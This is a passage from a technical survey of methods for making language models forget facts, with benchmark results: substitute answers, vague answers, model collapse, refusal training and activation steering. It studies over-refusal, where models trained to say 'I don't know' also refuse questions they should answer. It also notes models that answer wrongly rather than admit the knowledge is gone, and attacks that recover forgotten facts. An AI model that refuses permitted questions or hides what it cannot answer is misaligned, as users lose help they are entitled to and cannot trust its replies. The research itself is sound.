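AltPO left model utility on TOFU unchanged, but it did much more damage in a later test of unlearning knowledge about real people. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RWKU, a benchmark whose forget targets are 200 public figures. For each method, they divided the accuracy lost on retained knowledge by the accuracy lost on the forget set, and called the result the retain cost. A retain cost of 1 means that accuracy fell equally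 on both.

On Llama-3-8B, AltPO cut accuracy on the forget set from 92% to 28%, further than any other method in the comparison, but accuracy on retained knowledge fell from 92% to 53%. AltPO therefore lost 0.61 points of retained accuracy for each point it removed from the forget set. The same ratio was 0.28 for gradient ascent, 0.33 for NPO, 0.92 for a different DPO method that also uses false facts, and 1.30 for ordinary training on passages of false facts. TOFU's fictional authors are probably easier to remove without harming other knowledge because they have few connections to anything else the model knows.

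The drop in performance on the retain set does not measure whether answers are readable, which was the original reason for using substitutes. Gradient ascent also caused less forgetting, leaving accuracy on the forget set at 47%.

Ye and colleagues trace part of the damage to contradictions among the invented facts. One training passage may place Stephen King's birth in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Changing King's father and grandfather independently can also produce an impossible family, which is harder to spot. Ye and colleagues computed the gradient that each passage produces in ordinary training. The gradients pointed in opposing directions for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages, but for nearly half of the pairs of false ones. Opposing gradients partly cancel, and they argue that the resulting unstable training disturbs unrelated knowledge. Checking the passages for consistency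 reduced the damage but required more computation.

They did not run this gradient test on AltPO, whose five substitutes contradict one another by design to keep the model from becoming certain of any one. Their diagnosis implies that making the substitutes consistent might reduce the damage to other knowledge, but the model would then state a falsehood confidently, which using several answers was supposed to prevent.

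Ye and colleagues also found that training on false facts raised the rate of invented answers on unrelated subjects. Mekala and colleagues had seen the same problem in an earlier method and added the retain loss to AltPO partly to limit it.

### ReLearn: vague answers instead of false ones

A substitute answer doesn't have to contain a false fact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, replaced the original answers with relevant but deliberately vague ones. DeepSeek-V3, a separate language model, wrote their training data in several steps:

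1. **Vary the question.** For each question in the forget set, DeepSeek-V3 writes a simple rephrasing, a version with added context, a version with typing errors and a version that approaches the fact from another angle.
2. **Write a vague answer to each version.** The answer must suit the question without revealing the original content or introducing new sensitive details.
3. **Check the answers.** A language model reasons through each one against a list of safety criteria and sends failures back for rewriting.
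4. **Split the answers into sentence completions.** The model then also learns to continue a statement about the subject, and does not depend on the question format.
5. **Add general data.** An equal amount of material from a set of Wikipedia questions and a set of chatbot instructions guards against the loss of other abilities.

The loss contains no reversed term:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReLearn}} = {}& \mathbb{E}_{\text{rewritten + general}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]\\ & + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\right]\end{aligned}$$

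The last term is retain-KL. The other two are ordinary training.

The forget set includes isabella.marquez@futuramail.es, the email address of an invented person. One variant of the question is "WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?", and its substitute answer recommends writing to a designated electronic correspondence portal. Another substitute answer mentions "a standard address format associated with her name". This answer was meant to be safe, but it reveals part of the address, which begins with her name.

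Xu and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing the model's answer with the original one. An answer counts as forgotten if it covers less than 30% of the original's key names and terms, or if a second model classifies the two as contradictory. Gibberish therefore counts as forgotten, because it contains no key terms. The Knowledge Forgetting Rate is the share of answers that count as forgotten. The Knowledge Retention Rate is the share of answers to retain-set questions that cover more than 30% of the key terms and don't contradict the original.

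They therefore measured language quality separately. Perplexity was again misleading for repetitive text, since a model that replied with "at" 128 times scored an excellent 1.30. Their Linguistic Score combines perplexity with two measures of vocabulary richness that researchers have used to study the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. They also had GPT-4o rate each answer's fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

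The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-chat on KnowUnDo, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote about private details. The three columns on the right describe the model's answers to forget prompts.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Linguistic Score | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
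| NPO + retain training | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| NPO + retain-KL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 4.65 | 3.49 |
| ReLearn | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 4.94 | 4.10 |

NPO with retain-KL also produced fluent answers, so its main weakness was losing most of the knowledge it should have kept. On TOFU, ReLearn again scored 0.85 for forgetting, with 0.89 for retention, while NPO with ordinary retain training scored 0.95 and 0.47. Vagueness lowered the relevance of answers to TOFU's forget prompts from 4.32 before unlearning to 3.55.

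Three volunteers who did not know which model wrote each answer agreed with the automatic ratings. They gave ReLearn 4.90 out of 5 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance, while gradient ascent and NPO scored below 1.25 on both. MMLU accuracy was nearly the same for all three, at 44.9% for ReLearn, 44.2% for gradient ascent and 44.3% for NPO, so a multiple-choice test can fail to show that a model no longer writes fluent, relevant answers.

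Xu and colleagues explain that breakdown as a "probability seesaw". When training pushes down the most likely token, the runner-up replaces it, as with "Ron" and "Hermione", and may be nearly as revealing. A model trained with NPO gave Marquez's email address as isabella.marquez@futuromail.es, which is one letter off. Further training pushes down the runner-up too, until the probability spreads over unrelated tokens. If the original model put nearly all its probability on a single token, as Google's small Gemma model did, the probability spreads this way immediately.

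They found a similar difference inside the network by reading out the words each layer favored after the prompt "The mailing address for Carlos Rivera is". In the original model, the later layers moved from general ideas such as "address" and "location" to the answer. In the ReLearn model, the later layers still favored related words but not the answer. The NPO model reached "address" before the 20th layer and then favored only "at".

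ReLearn can partly repair such damage. When applied to a model already unlearned with NPO, it raised retention from 0.25 to 0.40 and the Linguistic Score on forget prompts from 0.03 to 0.11, but forgetting fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The repaired model still retained much less than one that had never gone through NPO.

A difference in measurement may explain why ReLearn succeeded when training toward new answers was not enough in AltPO's ablations. The ablations used forget quality, which depends on probabilities, while Xu and colleagues scored only what the model wrote. A model could pass their test by writing something vague and still assign the true answer a high probability.

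Generating the data cost about $0.42 per benchmark, and data generation and training together took four hours on KnowUnDo. Xu and colleagues warn that generating the data may not scale easily to larger forget sets. It also requires passing the private answers to another language model.

### Partial Model Collapse

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, object to putting private answers into the training objective. Gradient ascent, NPO and AltPO repeatedly use the exact text that someone wanted removed, which conflicts with the principle of using as little private data as possible. The person doing the unlearning may also not have the true answer. Their method, Partial Model Collapse (PMC), requires only the sensitive questions. It trains on answers sampled from the model as it changes, rather than on a fixed replacement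 such as a refusal or an invented fact.

The idea comes from a known failure in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses variety. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes the end result as repetitive text. For example, suppose a model only names Canadian cities, each with a certain probability. Each round of training samples 20 names from the model and sets each city's new probability to its share of the sample. A city with a probability of 5% has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of not appearing, in which case its probability drops to zero permanently. Over many rounds, cities disappear this way until only one remains. Scholten and colleagues prove that if every round also includes fixed examples of chosen cities, those cities survive and the probability of every other city tends to zero.

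For a language model there is usually no list of good answers to include, so PMC selects from what the model writes. For each forget prompt, it draws several answers and scores each one by how little it overlaps with the answer the model gave before unlearning:

$$r(x) = 1 - \text{ROUGE-L}(x, y_{\text{original}})$$

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The model then trains on the highest-scoring answer, alongside ordinary training on the retain set. This process repeats with fresh samples.

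Scholten and colleagues prove that the average score approaches its maximum and that its variance vanishes if the original model gives some probability to answers with the maximum score. To see why, suppose that 10% of a model's answers have the maximum score and that PMC draws five at a time. The chance that at least one of the five has that score is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. If the model learns the selected answers perfectly, 41% of its answers will have that score in the next round and 93% in the round after that.

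The proof assumes perfect training and no sampling error. Sampling error eliminated the cities, but the guarantee for language models depends on selecting the best answer, so the method resembles accidental collapse less closely than its name suggests. The guarantee also covers only the score, and both nonsense and empty replies score well because they share few or no words with the original answer.

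PMC led to invented answers, gibberish or statements such as "The answer is not available". Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct often collapsed to empty replies on forget prompts. Scholten and colleagues say they did not optimize for coherence and that a different reward could penalize nonsense. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses such a reward in a related method, where a language model judges whether each sampled answer conceals the target knowledge and remains readable.

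PMC was designed to remove information from a model's output, and it did that well. Its designers tested it on three models with up to 12 billion parameters, unlearning 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU and trying 100 settings for each method. PMC balanced forgetting and retained answers, both scored by word overlap, better than gradient ascent, NPO or training on refusals. It lowered MMLU accuracy by one to two percentage points from that of the original models. The largest loss on the general tests was on ARC-easy, where the small model Phi-1.5 fell from 76.2% to 68.9%. Utility also dropped sharply when the answers to forget prompts collapsed, then recovered quickly.

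Two further experiments by Scholten and colleagues support the objection to training against the true answers. The first tested for the kind of damage that gradient ascent does to the phrase "my name is". On Wikipedia passages, NPO lowered the probability of tokens that also appear in the forget set by an average of 0.12, compared with a model that never saw that set. Some tokens' probabilities fell from nearly 1 to zero, while the changes under PMC centered on zero. For the second, they turned 84 forget-set questions into multiple-choice form. With NPO, but not with PMC, an option given an extremely low probability was often the correct one, so an outsider could recover the fact by picking the least likely answer.

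PMC can still involve private data. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the first samples may contain the sensitive fact, and the score compares each new answer with the original one, which contains the fact if the model knew it. Drawing samples also takes time. Unlearning took about 20 minutes for the Llama model but about 200 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and Phi-1.5 needed at least ten samples per question to reach the maximum score.

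### UNDIAL: a fixed target for each token

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, keep the older practice of changing one token at a time, but need no dictionary, reinforced model or written substitutes. They take the original model's logits at each position, subtract a constant γ from the logit of the token to be forgotten, and convert the result into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = \text{softmax}\left(z_{\text{original}} - \gamma\, e_{x_t}\right)$$

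Here $z_{\text{original}}$ is the list of logits and $e_{x_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the actual token and 0 everywhere else. The model then trains to match these probabilities. The target is fixed, so training settles once the model reaches it, unlike gradient ascent, which has no endpoint.

When a model completes a sentence naming Harry Potter's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" can leave "Hermione" as the most likely next word. This breaks a memorized passage but doesn't remove the fact from the model.

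Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on text that GPT-Neo, an older open model, had memorized. They measured the model's writing with MAUVE, a score for open-ended text on which higher is better. The original model scored 0.718. With memorization cut roughly in half, UNDIAL scored 0.674 and NPO 0.685. Under stronger unlearning, UNDIAL fell to 0.450 and NPO to 0.026. UNDIAL works on running text and needs no retain set. A version that adjusts only nouns and names preserved language better. The prompts for these scores were openings of Wikipedia articles, so the scores measure general writing, not the model's replies about the unlearned material.

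## Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

Substitute answers are fluent, but most are false, and even the vague ones can hint at the removed fact. A refusal target avoids both problems by training the model to answer every forget prompt with a prewritten sentence such as "I don't know". Because the sentence is prewritten, the reply is fluent and predictable, and it makes no claim about the subject.

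Yuan and colleagues measured how often a model invents things when nobody trains it to refuse. They asked a model retrained without some of the fictional authors in TOFU about those authors, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers to be fabrications. If such an author were a real person who had asked for deletion, readers might believe the false details and spread them, and the person might have to publish the true ones to correct them. Users also could not tell whether the errors came from unlearning or from the model's general tendency to make mistakes.

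Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, make a similar case for what they call "controllability". They want an unlearned model to say clearly that it can't answer, in a coherent reply that fits the question. In one test, they ask for the date of an invented contract between two companies. The correct answer is 06-02-1998. A model retrained without the contract answered 05-09-2002, and a model unlearned with NPO answered 05-09-2019. Both answers are readable but wrong, and a user has no reason to doubt either.

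### Relabeling the forget set

Maini and colleagues included refusal training among the methods they tried when they introduced TOFU. They replaced the answer to each forget-set question with one of 100 variants of "I don't know", chosen at random, and then fine-tuned the model on the result together with the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

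Here $y_{\text{idk}}$ is the refusal. Both terms are ordinary next-token losses, so the objective has no negated term that could spread probability over random tokens.

This loss also has no term that lowers the probability of the original answer. The DPO version adds one by using the refusal as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected answer. Maini and colleagues tried it but found it unstable and difficult to optimize, so they kept the simpler loss. But with that loss, the model's utility dropped sharply at first while forget quality improved, then recovered while forget quality declined. They attribute this pattern to competition between the two terms.

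A model trained to refuse may still not learn to write a fluent refusal. The DPO model in the AltPO experiments also had refusals as its training targets, but it answered a question with "hh alloof".

### Over-refusal

The main drawback of refusal training is that the model may also refuse questions it should answer. In TOFU, a forget question and a retain question may differ in little more than the author's name. A model that learns to answer "I don't know" about one invented writer's awards will probably give the same answer about another's.

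Yuan and colleagues explain why the usual retain losses don't prevent this. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of correct answers on the forget set, and the drop spreads to the retain set. Ordinary retain training counteracts that damage directly by raising the probability of correct answers there. Refusal training has little effect on the probability of correct answers but makes refusals more likely for both kinds of question. The usual retain losses limit refusals only indirectly, since making the correct answer more likely leaves less probability for other responses. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about 5% of TOFU's authors, it refused most questions in both sets, so its word overlap with the correct answers fell almost as fast on the retain set as on the forget set.

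A model can refuse a question while still giving the correct answer a high probability, probably because of how that probability is measured. The metric averages over all the answer's tokens, predicting each one after the correct tokens before it, but whether the model answers or refuses depends mostly on the first token or two. If "I" becomes more likely than "The" at the start, the model refuses, even though the rest of the correct answer can remain as likely as before once "The" is in place.

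Their remedy is an answer-preservation loss, which replaces the ordinary retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For each retain-set question x with correct answer y, the loss compares the probability of y with that of a randomly chosen refusal. It resembles DPO but needs no reference model. Its gradient pushes the refusal down and the correct answer up, both multiplied by the weight

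$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

When β = 0.1, for example, and the correct answer is $e^{30}$ times as likely as the refusal, the weight is $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 0.05, and the loss has little effect. If refusals then spread beyond the forget set and cut the ratio to $e^{5}$, the weight rises to $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.38. The correction becomes roughly eight times stronger while the correct answer is still much more likely than the refusal.

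On TOFU, this loss kept utility stable whether the model had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, while the other refusal methods lost utility quickly on the two larger sets. Yuan and colleagues also removed authors in nine successive rounds of 10%. Utility declined over the last few rounds and ended near zero, when only a tenth of the authors remained in the retain set. The model still answered questions about those authors, but it failed on real authors and general facts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a small retain set is so easy to fit that the weight W becomes tiny. Adding unrelated chatbot instructions to bring the retain set to 2,000 examples reduced the decline.

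### Forgetting real people

Yuan and colleagues then tested refusal training on knowledge a model had acquired in its original training. The forget set was 20 real people Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned a lot about, and the retain set was 20 others. They used another 20 people, who did not appear in the unlearning data, to test whether the model still answered questions about neighboring subjects.

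In the table, higher is better in every column. TriviaQA is a quiz of short factual questions, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

| Version | Utility on neighboring people | Forgetting | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.615 | 0.304 | 0.511 | 0.638 | 0.755 |
| Refusal DPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.000 | 0.857 | 0.086 | 0.622 | 0.725 |
| Refusal relabeling, ordinary retain loss | 0.000 | 0.821 | 0.248 | 0.625 | 0.745 |
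| Refusal relabeling, answer preservation | 0.531 | 0.824 | 0.336 | 0.620 | 0.732 |

Utility here is a harmonic mean of several measures, so a single measure near zero pulls the score close to zero. Still, the two models with an ordinary retain loss had become useless for answering questions about people they were supposed to remember. Answer preservation restored most of the ability to answer those questions without weakening the forgetting.

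It did much less for general knowledge. The TriviaQA score still fell by about a third, from 0.511 to 0.336, although MMLU barely changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the TriviaQA score fell because its short questions and answers look like those in the forget set. MMLU's multiple-choice questions look quite different.

### Refusals that follow the form of the question

If refusals spread to questions resembling the training data, the model may also fail to refuse when a question about the forgotten subject looks different. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this on prominent people such as Stephen King. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse direct questions about each person, then measured the probability of the correct answer when they asked for facts in other formats.

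| Question | Original model | Refusal relabeling | Refusal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, direct question | 46.1% | 19.3% | 23.5% |
| Forget set, fill in the blank | 77.5% | 51.1% | 56.3% |
| Forget set, multiple choice | 71.5% | 67.4% | 68.3% |
| Retain set, direct question | 58.9% | 30.5% | 39.4% |

Relabeling cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions about people the model should forget, but by only 6% on multiple-choice questions about them, so most of the knowledge was evidently still in the model. It also cut the probability by 48% on direct questions about people the model should have remembered. The training had changed how the model responded to direct questions, and the effect was only modestly larger for the people it should forget.

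Relabeling was no more selective on a second model, Mistral-7B. It lowered the probability of correct multiple-choice answers by 11% on the forget set and 12% on the retain set.

Refusal training also breaks down when a user asks two things at once. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put one forget question and one retain question in the same prompt, in both orders, and scored how much of each correct answer the model gave. Their separability score is

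$$\text{SEPS} = \max(R - F,\; 0)$$

where R is the average score on the retain question over the two orders and F is the average on the forget question. A model that answers every retain question and withholds every forget answer scores 1. A model that answers everything, or refuses everything, scores about 0.

Llama2-chat-7B was trained to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. Refusal relabeling with answer preservation kept its utility between 0.61 and 0.68 on single questions, but its separability scores were only 0.28, 0.15 and 0.15. Replacing answer preservation with ordinary retain training lowered the scores to 0.20, 0.00 and 0.07. Gradient ascent and NPO always scored below 0.07, because a single forget question also disrupted the answer to the retain question.

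The refusal-trained models tended to answer the first of two questions and reject the second. This looked like success when the retain question came first, because they answered it and withheld the forgotten fact. But when the forget question came first, they revealed the forgotten fact and rejected the retain question. They also rejected the second question when both came from the retain set, and did worse on it than on a forget question asked alone. With two forget questions, they revealed the answer to the first more often than when it was asked alone. Jeung and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to prompts containing one question, which they either answered or refused.

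Their fix is to train on prompts that combine a retain question and a forget question, in both orders. The target response gives the correct answer to the retain question and "I don't know" to the forget question. This raised separability to 0.55 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors. It also worked better than earlier methods on prompts with up to eight questions, where most models either answered everything or refused everything. Jeung and colleagues note that this training can slightly reduce utility and forgetting on single questions compared with the best existing methods.

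### Using refusals the model already knows

Most chat models already decline some requests, including harmful ones and questions about things that do not exist. LUNAR uses this ability. Like RMU, it changes a model's internal activations on forget text, but it moves them toward the region where the model declines to answer rather than toward a random point.

The method has three steps:

1. **Collect reference prompts that the model declines.** Shen and colleagues used either harmful requests or 200 questions about fictitious objects, which GPT-4 wrote.
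2. **Compute a direction.** At one layer, they average the activations over the reference prompts and subtract the average over the forget set. The result, r, points from the forgotten subject toward refusal.
3. **Train the layer.** Activations on the forget set should move by r from their original values, and activations on the retain set should stay where they were.

*LUNAR* describes the shift as simply r, and *TULIP* (2026), a later paper on choosing which layers to edit, writes the loss with a coefficient c that controls its size:

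$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\| a_\theta(x) - a_{\text{ref}}(x) - c\,r \right\|_2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\| a_\theta(x) - a_{\text{ref}}(x) \right\|_2$$

Here $a_\theta(x)$ is the layer's output in the model being trained, and $a_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is its output in the original model. Only one weight matrix in the chosen layer changes, so training takes little compute.

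RMU sends every forget prompt to the same point, but LUNAR moves them all by the same amount. This preserves the differences between the prompts, which may be why LUNAR's refusals still fit the question. When asked about the contract date, the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. A model trained with refusal DPO replied, "I'm not sure what you're asking."

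The choice of layer affects fluency. An earlier method picks the layer where the shift most increases the probability that a reply begins with "I", as many refusals do. Shen and colleagues found that this could produce a string of repeated "I"s. They instead generate replies with each candidate layer and score each reply by its similarity to a suitable refusal, minus its similarity to refusals that give an irrelevant reason, such as danger. The subtraction matters because the model may have learned to refuse from examples of harmful requests, and could fluently but absurdly call a contract date dangerous.

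A single score, based on word overlap with the correct answers, measures both forgetting and retention. A perfect method scores 0, and higher scores are worse. On the invented contracts with Llama2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8, refusal DPO 22.8 and NPO 39.8. On TOFU with the same model, LUNAR and refusal DPO were almost level, at 14.9 and 15.2, but with Qwen2-7B, LUNAR scored 14.3 and refusal DPO 60.7.

LUNAR's replies also came closest to a set of desirable refusals, scoring 0.68 on the contracts against 0.52 for DPO. The comparison is biased toward LUNAR because Shen and colleagues selected its layer using a very similar measure. The method depends on the base model's ability to refuse. Shen and colleagues found that models often lose some ability to admit ignorance during fine-tuning, and that harmful requests work better as reference prompts in those cases.

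### Adding refusals after RMU

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) applies a similar idea to a model already unlearned with RMU. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Unlearners Can Lie* because RMU models often lack the removed knowledge but don't state this in their answers. Doing so is part of a broader standard they call honest unlearning. An RMU model refused only about 1% of the time when they tested it on WMDP's biology questions, which they had rewritten as open-ended questions.

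They take 20 prompts that the RMU model does refuse and extract from its activations a refusal direction, r. Training then continues with RMU's forget loss, but with r in place of the random direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)} \sum_{t \in x} \left\| h_\theta(t) - c\,r \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the forget text and $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$. Layers 18 and 25 gave the best results.

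Gu and colleagues asked a follow-up question after each refusal to see whether the model would keep refusing. The table gives the share of all questions that the model refused. BLUR is another method that disrupts activations on forget text.

| Method | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal relabeling with answer preservation | 63.4% | 26.2% |
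| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

Refusal relabeling produced slightly more refusals than ReVa at first, but a simple follow-up question undid more than half of them. Gu and colleagues argue that this kind of training links particular wordings to the phrase "I don't know" and so fails when the wording changes. ReVa took about six minutes on two GPUs, compared with three and a half hours for refusal relabeling with answer preservation.

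Even with ReVa, the model failed to refuse more than a third of the questions. ReVa also helped little on multiple-choice questions. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model trained with RMU and ReVa chose it only 7% of the time, compared with 19% for the model trained with RMU and refusal relabeling.

### Refusals in reasoning models

Reasoning models can reveal a fact in their chain of thought even if the answer is a refusal. R²MU, a version of RMU for these models, also scrambles the activations on reasoning steps. In one example, a model unlearned this way responded to a question about an invented health writer by repeating "to become" without ever reaching an answer.

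*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) avoids such failures by leaving the model's weights unchanged and intervening as the model writes. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning for information from the forget set. When it finds a leak, the program deletes that sentence and everything after it, then inserts a "corrective embedding", a short sequence of learned vectors that takes the place of ordinary tokens in the model's input. The model continues from there, and the program checks the new text in the same way.

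Maccoby and Wang train the embedding so that the continuation is a refusal:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{idk}} + \max(0,\; m_f - \mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}}) + \max(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} - m_r)$$

The three losses on the right measure how unlikely the model is to follow the embedding with a refusal, the original leaking text, and a sentence of reasoning about a retained author, respectively. The first term makes the refusal likely. The second makes the leak unlikely, but drops to zero once the leaking text's loss reaches the margin $m_f$. The third keeps ordinary reasoning from becoming too unlikely, and the margin $m_r$ sets how strictly. At $m_r = 0$ the model gave more made-up answers, and at 3 or above its reasoning broke down more often. At $m_r = 1$, every reply in the test was a refusal.

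They compared REDaCT with other methods on a version of TOFU for reasoning models, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each final answer leaked the fact and classified the answers that did not. The table shows the results for the 400 questions about the forgotten 10% of authors, with counts calculated from the published rates. In the refusal-training row, the model was trained to produce chains of thought that end in "I don't know".

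| Method | Leaked the fact | Invented an answer | Refused coherently | Reasoning collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal training | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 |
| R²MU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 |
| REDaCT | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Refusal training produced only 28 coherent refusals in 400 attempts. It produced 20 in 40 questions on the smallest forget set, but only 8 in 200 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. A refusal target alone also doesn't guarantee fluent output, since 31 of the 200 answers in the 5% test were incoherent. Most answers on the two larger sets still leaked the fact, so the training may have been too weak at the chosen settings, and these results don't establish how well refusal training can work on reasoning models at its best.

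REDaCT's perfect score comes partly from testing on the questions that supplied its training data. Maccoby and Wang therefore wrote new questions that each drew on several forgotten facts. The model leaked none of these facts in its final answers and refused 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the forget set. General utility barely changed, from 0.787 to 0.786. Replies to forget prompts took about 6% longer overall, because the extra text is only a short refusal.

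REDaCT removes nothing from the model, so anyone who runs the model without the classifier gets the original answers. The method therefore suits a company that serves the model from its own computers, but not one that publishes the weights.

### Training forgetting and refusal separately

A refusal target asks one loss to do two jobs: stop the model from using a fact and give it something to write instead. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, argue that each job needs its own mechanism, because refusal alone leaves the knowledge in place and deletion alone tends to produce gibberish or invented facts. They use a quantity called free energy, computed from all the logits $z_v$ for the next token:

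$$E = -T \log \sum_v e^{z_v / T}$$

T is a constant that scales the logits. Low energy means some tokens have high logits, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Their training separates the energies of forgotten and retained content. When a user later asks a question, an energy threshold identifies forgotten content and triggers a refusal.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, also separate forgetting from refusal, but they teach the refusal through training. They work with models that take both images and text, and their forget set consists of photographs and biographies of invented people. Their method, forget-aware self-distillation, uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. They give the teacher a prompt stating that the information is unavailable, so it answers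 that it doesn't know. The model being trained does not get this prompt but learns to match the teacher's predictions.

The training has three parts:

- **Refusal:** The model writes its own reply to a forget prompt, and at each token the loss compares its probabilities with the teacher's. Before the comparison, the program sets the teacher's probability for the forgotten answer to zero. Without this step, a reply that already contained the first half of a name could lead the teacher to supply the second half.
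- **Forgetting:** An NPO loss lowers the probability of the answer itself, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
- **Retention:** On retain-set questions, the teacher's prompt contains the correct answer, and the model learns to match its predictions there too.

Because the model trains on its own replies, it also learns how to continue after a bad start, which it wouldn't learn from fixed templates. Matching the teacher's full set of probabilities is meant to keep the model's refusals varied instead of repeating one stock phrase.

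Chen and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B after forgetting 5% of the people. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. GPT-4o mini rated refusal quality, with 5 as the best score.

| Version | Forget-set accuracy | Refusal quality | Retain-set accuracy | Refusals on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
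| Full method | 5.0% | 4.42 | 62.3% | 1.2% |
| Without the forgetting loss | 42.5% | 4.10 | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| Without the refusal teacher | 53.3% | 1.09 | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| Without hiding the answer from the teacher | 16.7% | 4.50 | 57.0% | 0.4% |
| Without the retain teacher | 3.3% | 5.00 | 2.2% | 100.0% |

Before unlearning, the model scored 61.7% on the forget set and 59.8% on the retain set. When trained without the forgetting loss, it still refused politely but could pick out the right answer 42.5% of the time. When trained without the retain teacher, it had the highest refusal quality but was the least useful, because it refused every retain-set question. This is an extreme case of the over-refusal that Yuan and colleagues had described.

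The full method held up when Chen and colleagues reworded the forget prompts or added text meant to get around refusals. It did less well on the benchmark's separate test set for forgetting, where accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%. Word overlap between the model's open-ended replies and the correct answers fell from 0.613 to 0.080 on the forget set, but only from 0.354 to 0.329 on the test set. The model had apparently learned to refuse the questions it was trained on, but often still answered those in the test set.

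## Coherent text without expertise: Erasure of Language Memory

Most methods that train on substitute answers or refusals need a forget set made of questions. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of a whole field, such as how to make biological weapons, is more likely to have research papers, and can't predict what users will ask. Gandikota and colleagues designed Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) for this situation. ELM lets the edited model write anything readable about the erased subject, as long as the original model would not classify the text as the work of an expert.

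"Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models" judges the result by four criteria. Innocence means that the knowledge is gone, both from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions and from its activations. Specificity means that the model performs as before on unrelated subjects. Seamlessness means that the model stays fluent on the erased subject, so that no breakdown reveals what the developer removed. Robustness means that an attacker can't recover the knowledge by searching for prompts that elicit it. According to the paper, RMU fails on seamlessness, while the Harry Potter method is fluent but fails on innocence.

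### Using the model to recognize expertise

A language model normally predicts a text from its context. Bayes' rule makes it possible to work backward and ask which context a text probably followed. Let $c_e$ be an expert context, such as "You are an expert in bioweapons", and let $c_n$ be the same sentence about a novice. The probability that a text x followed the expert context is

$$P(c_e \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c_e)\,P(c_e)}{P(x)}$$

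and the formula for the novice context has the same form. Gandikota and colleagues want a model that writes roughly as the original does, but favors text that looks more like a novice's than an expert's. Their target distribution is therefore

$$P^*(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(c_n \mid x)}{P(c_e \mid x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where η sets the strength of the change. Substituting Bayes' rule into the fraction cancels P(x) inside the parentheses. It leaves the factor $P(c_n)/P(c_e)$, which is the same for every text and so disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

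$$P^*(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid c_n)}{P(x \mid c_e)}\right)^{\eta}$$

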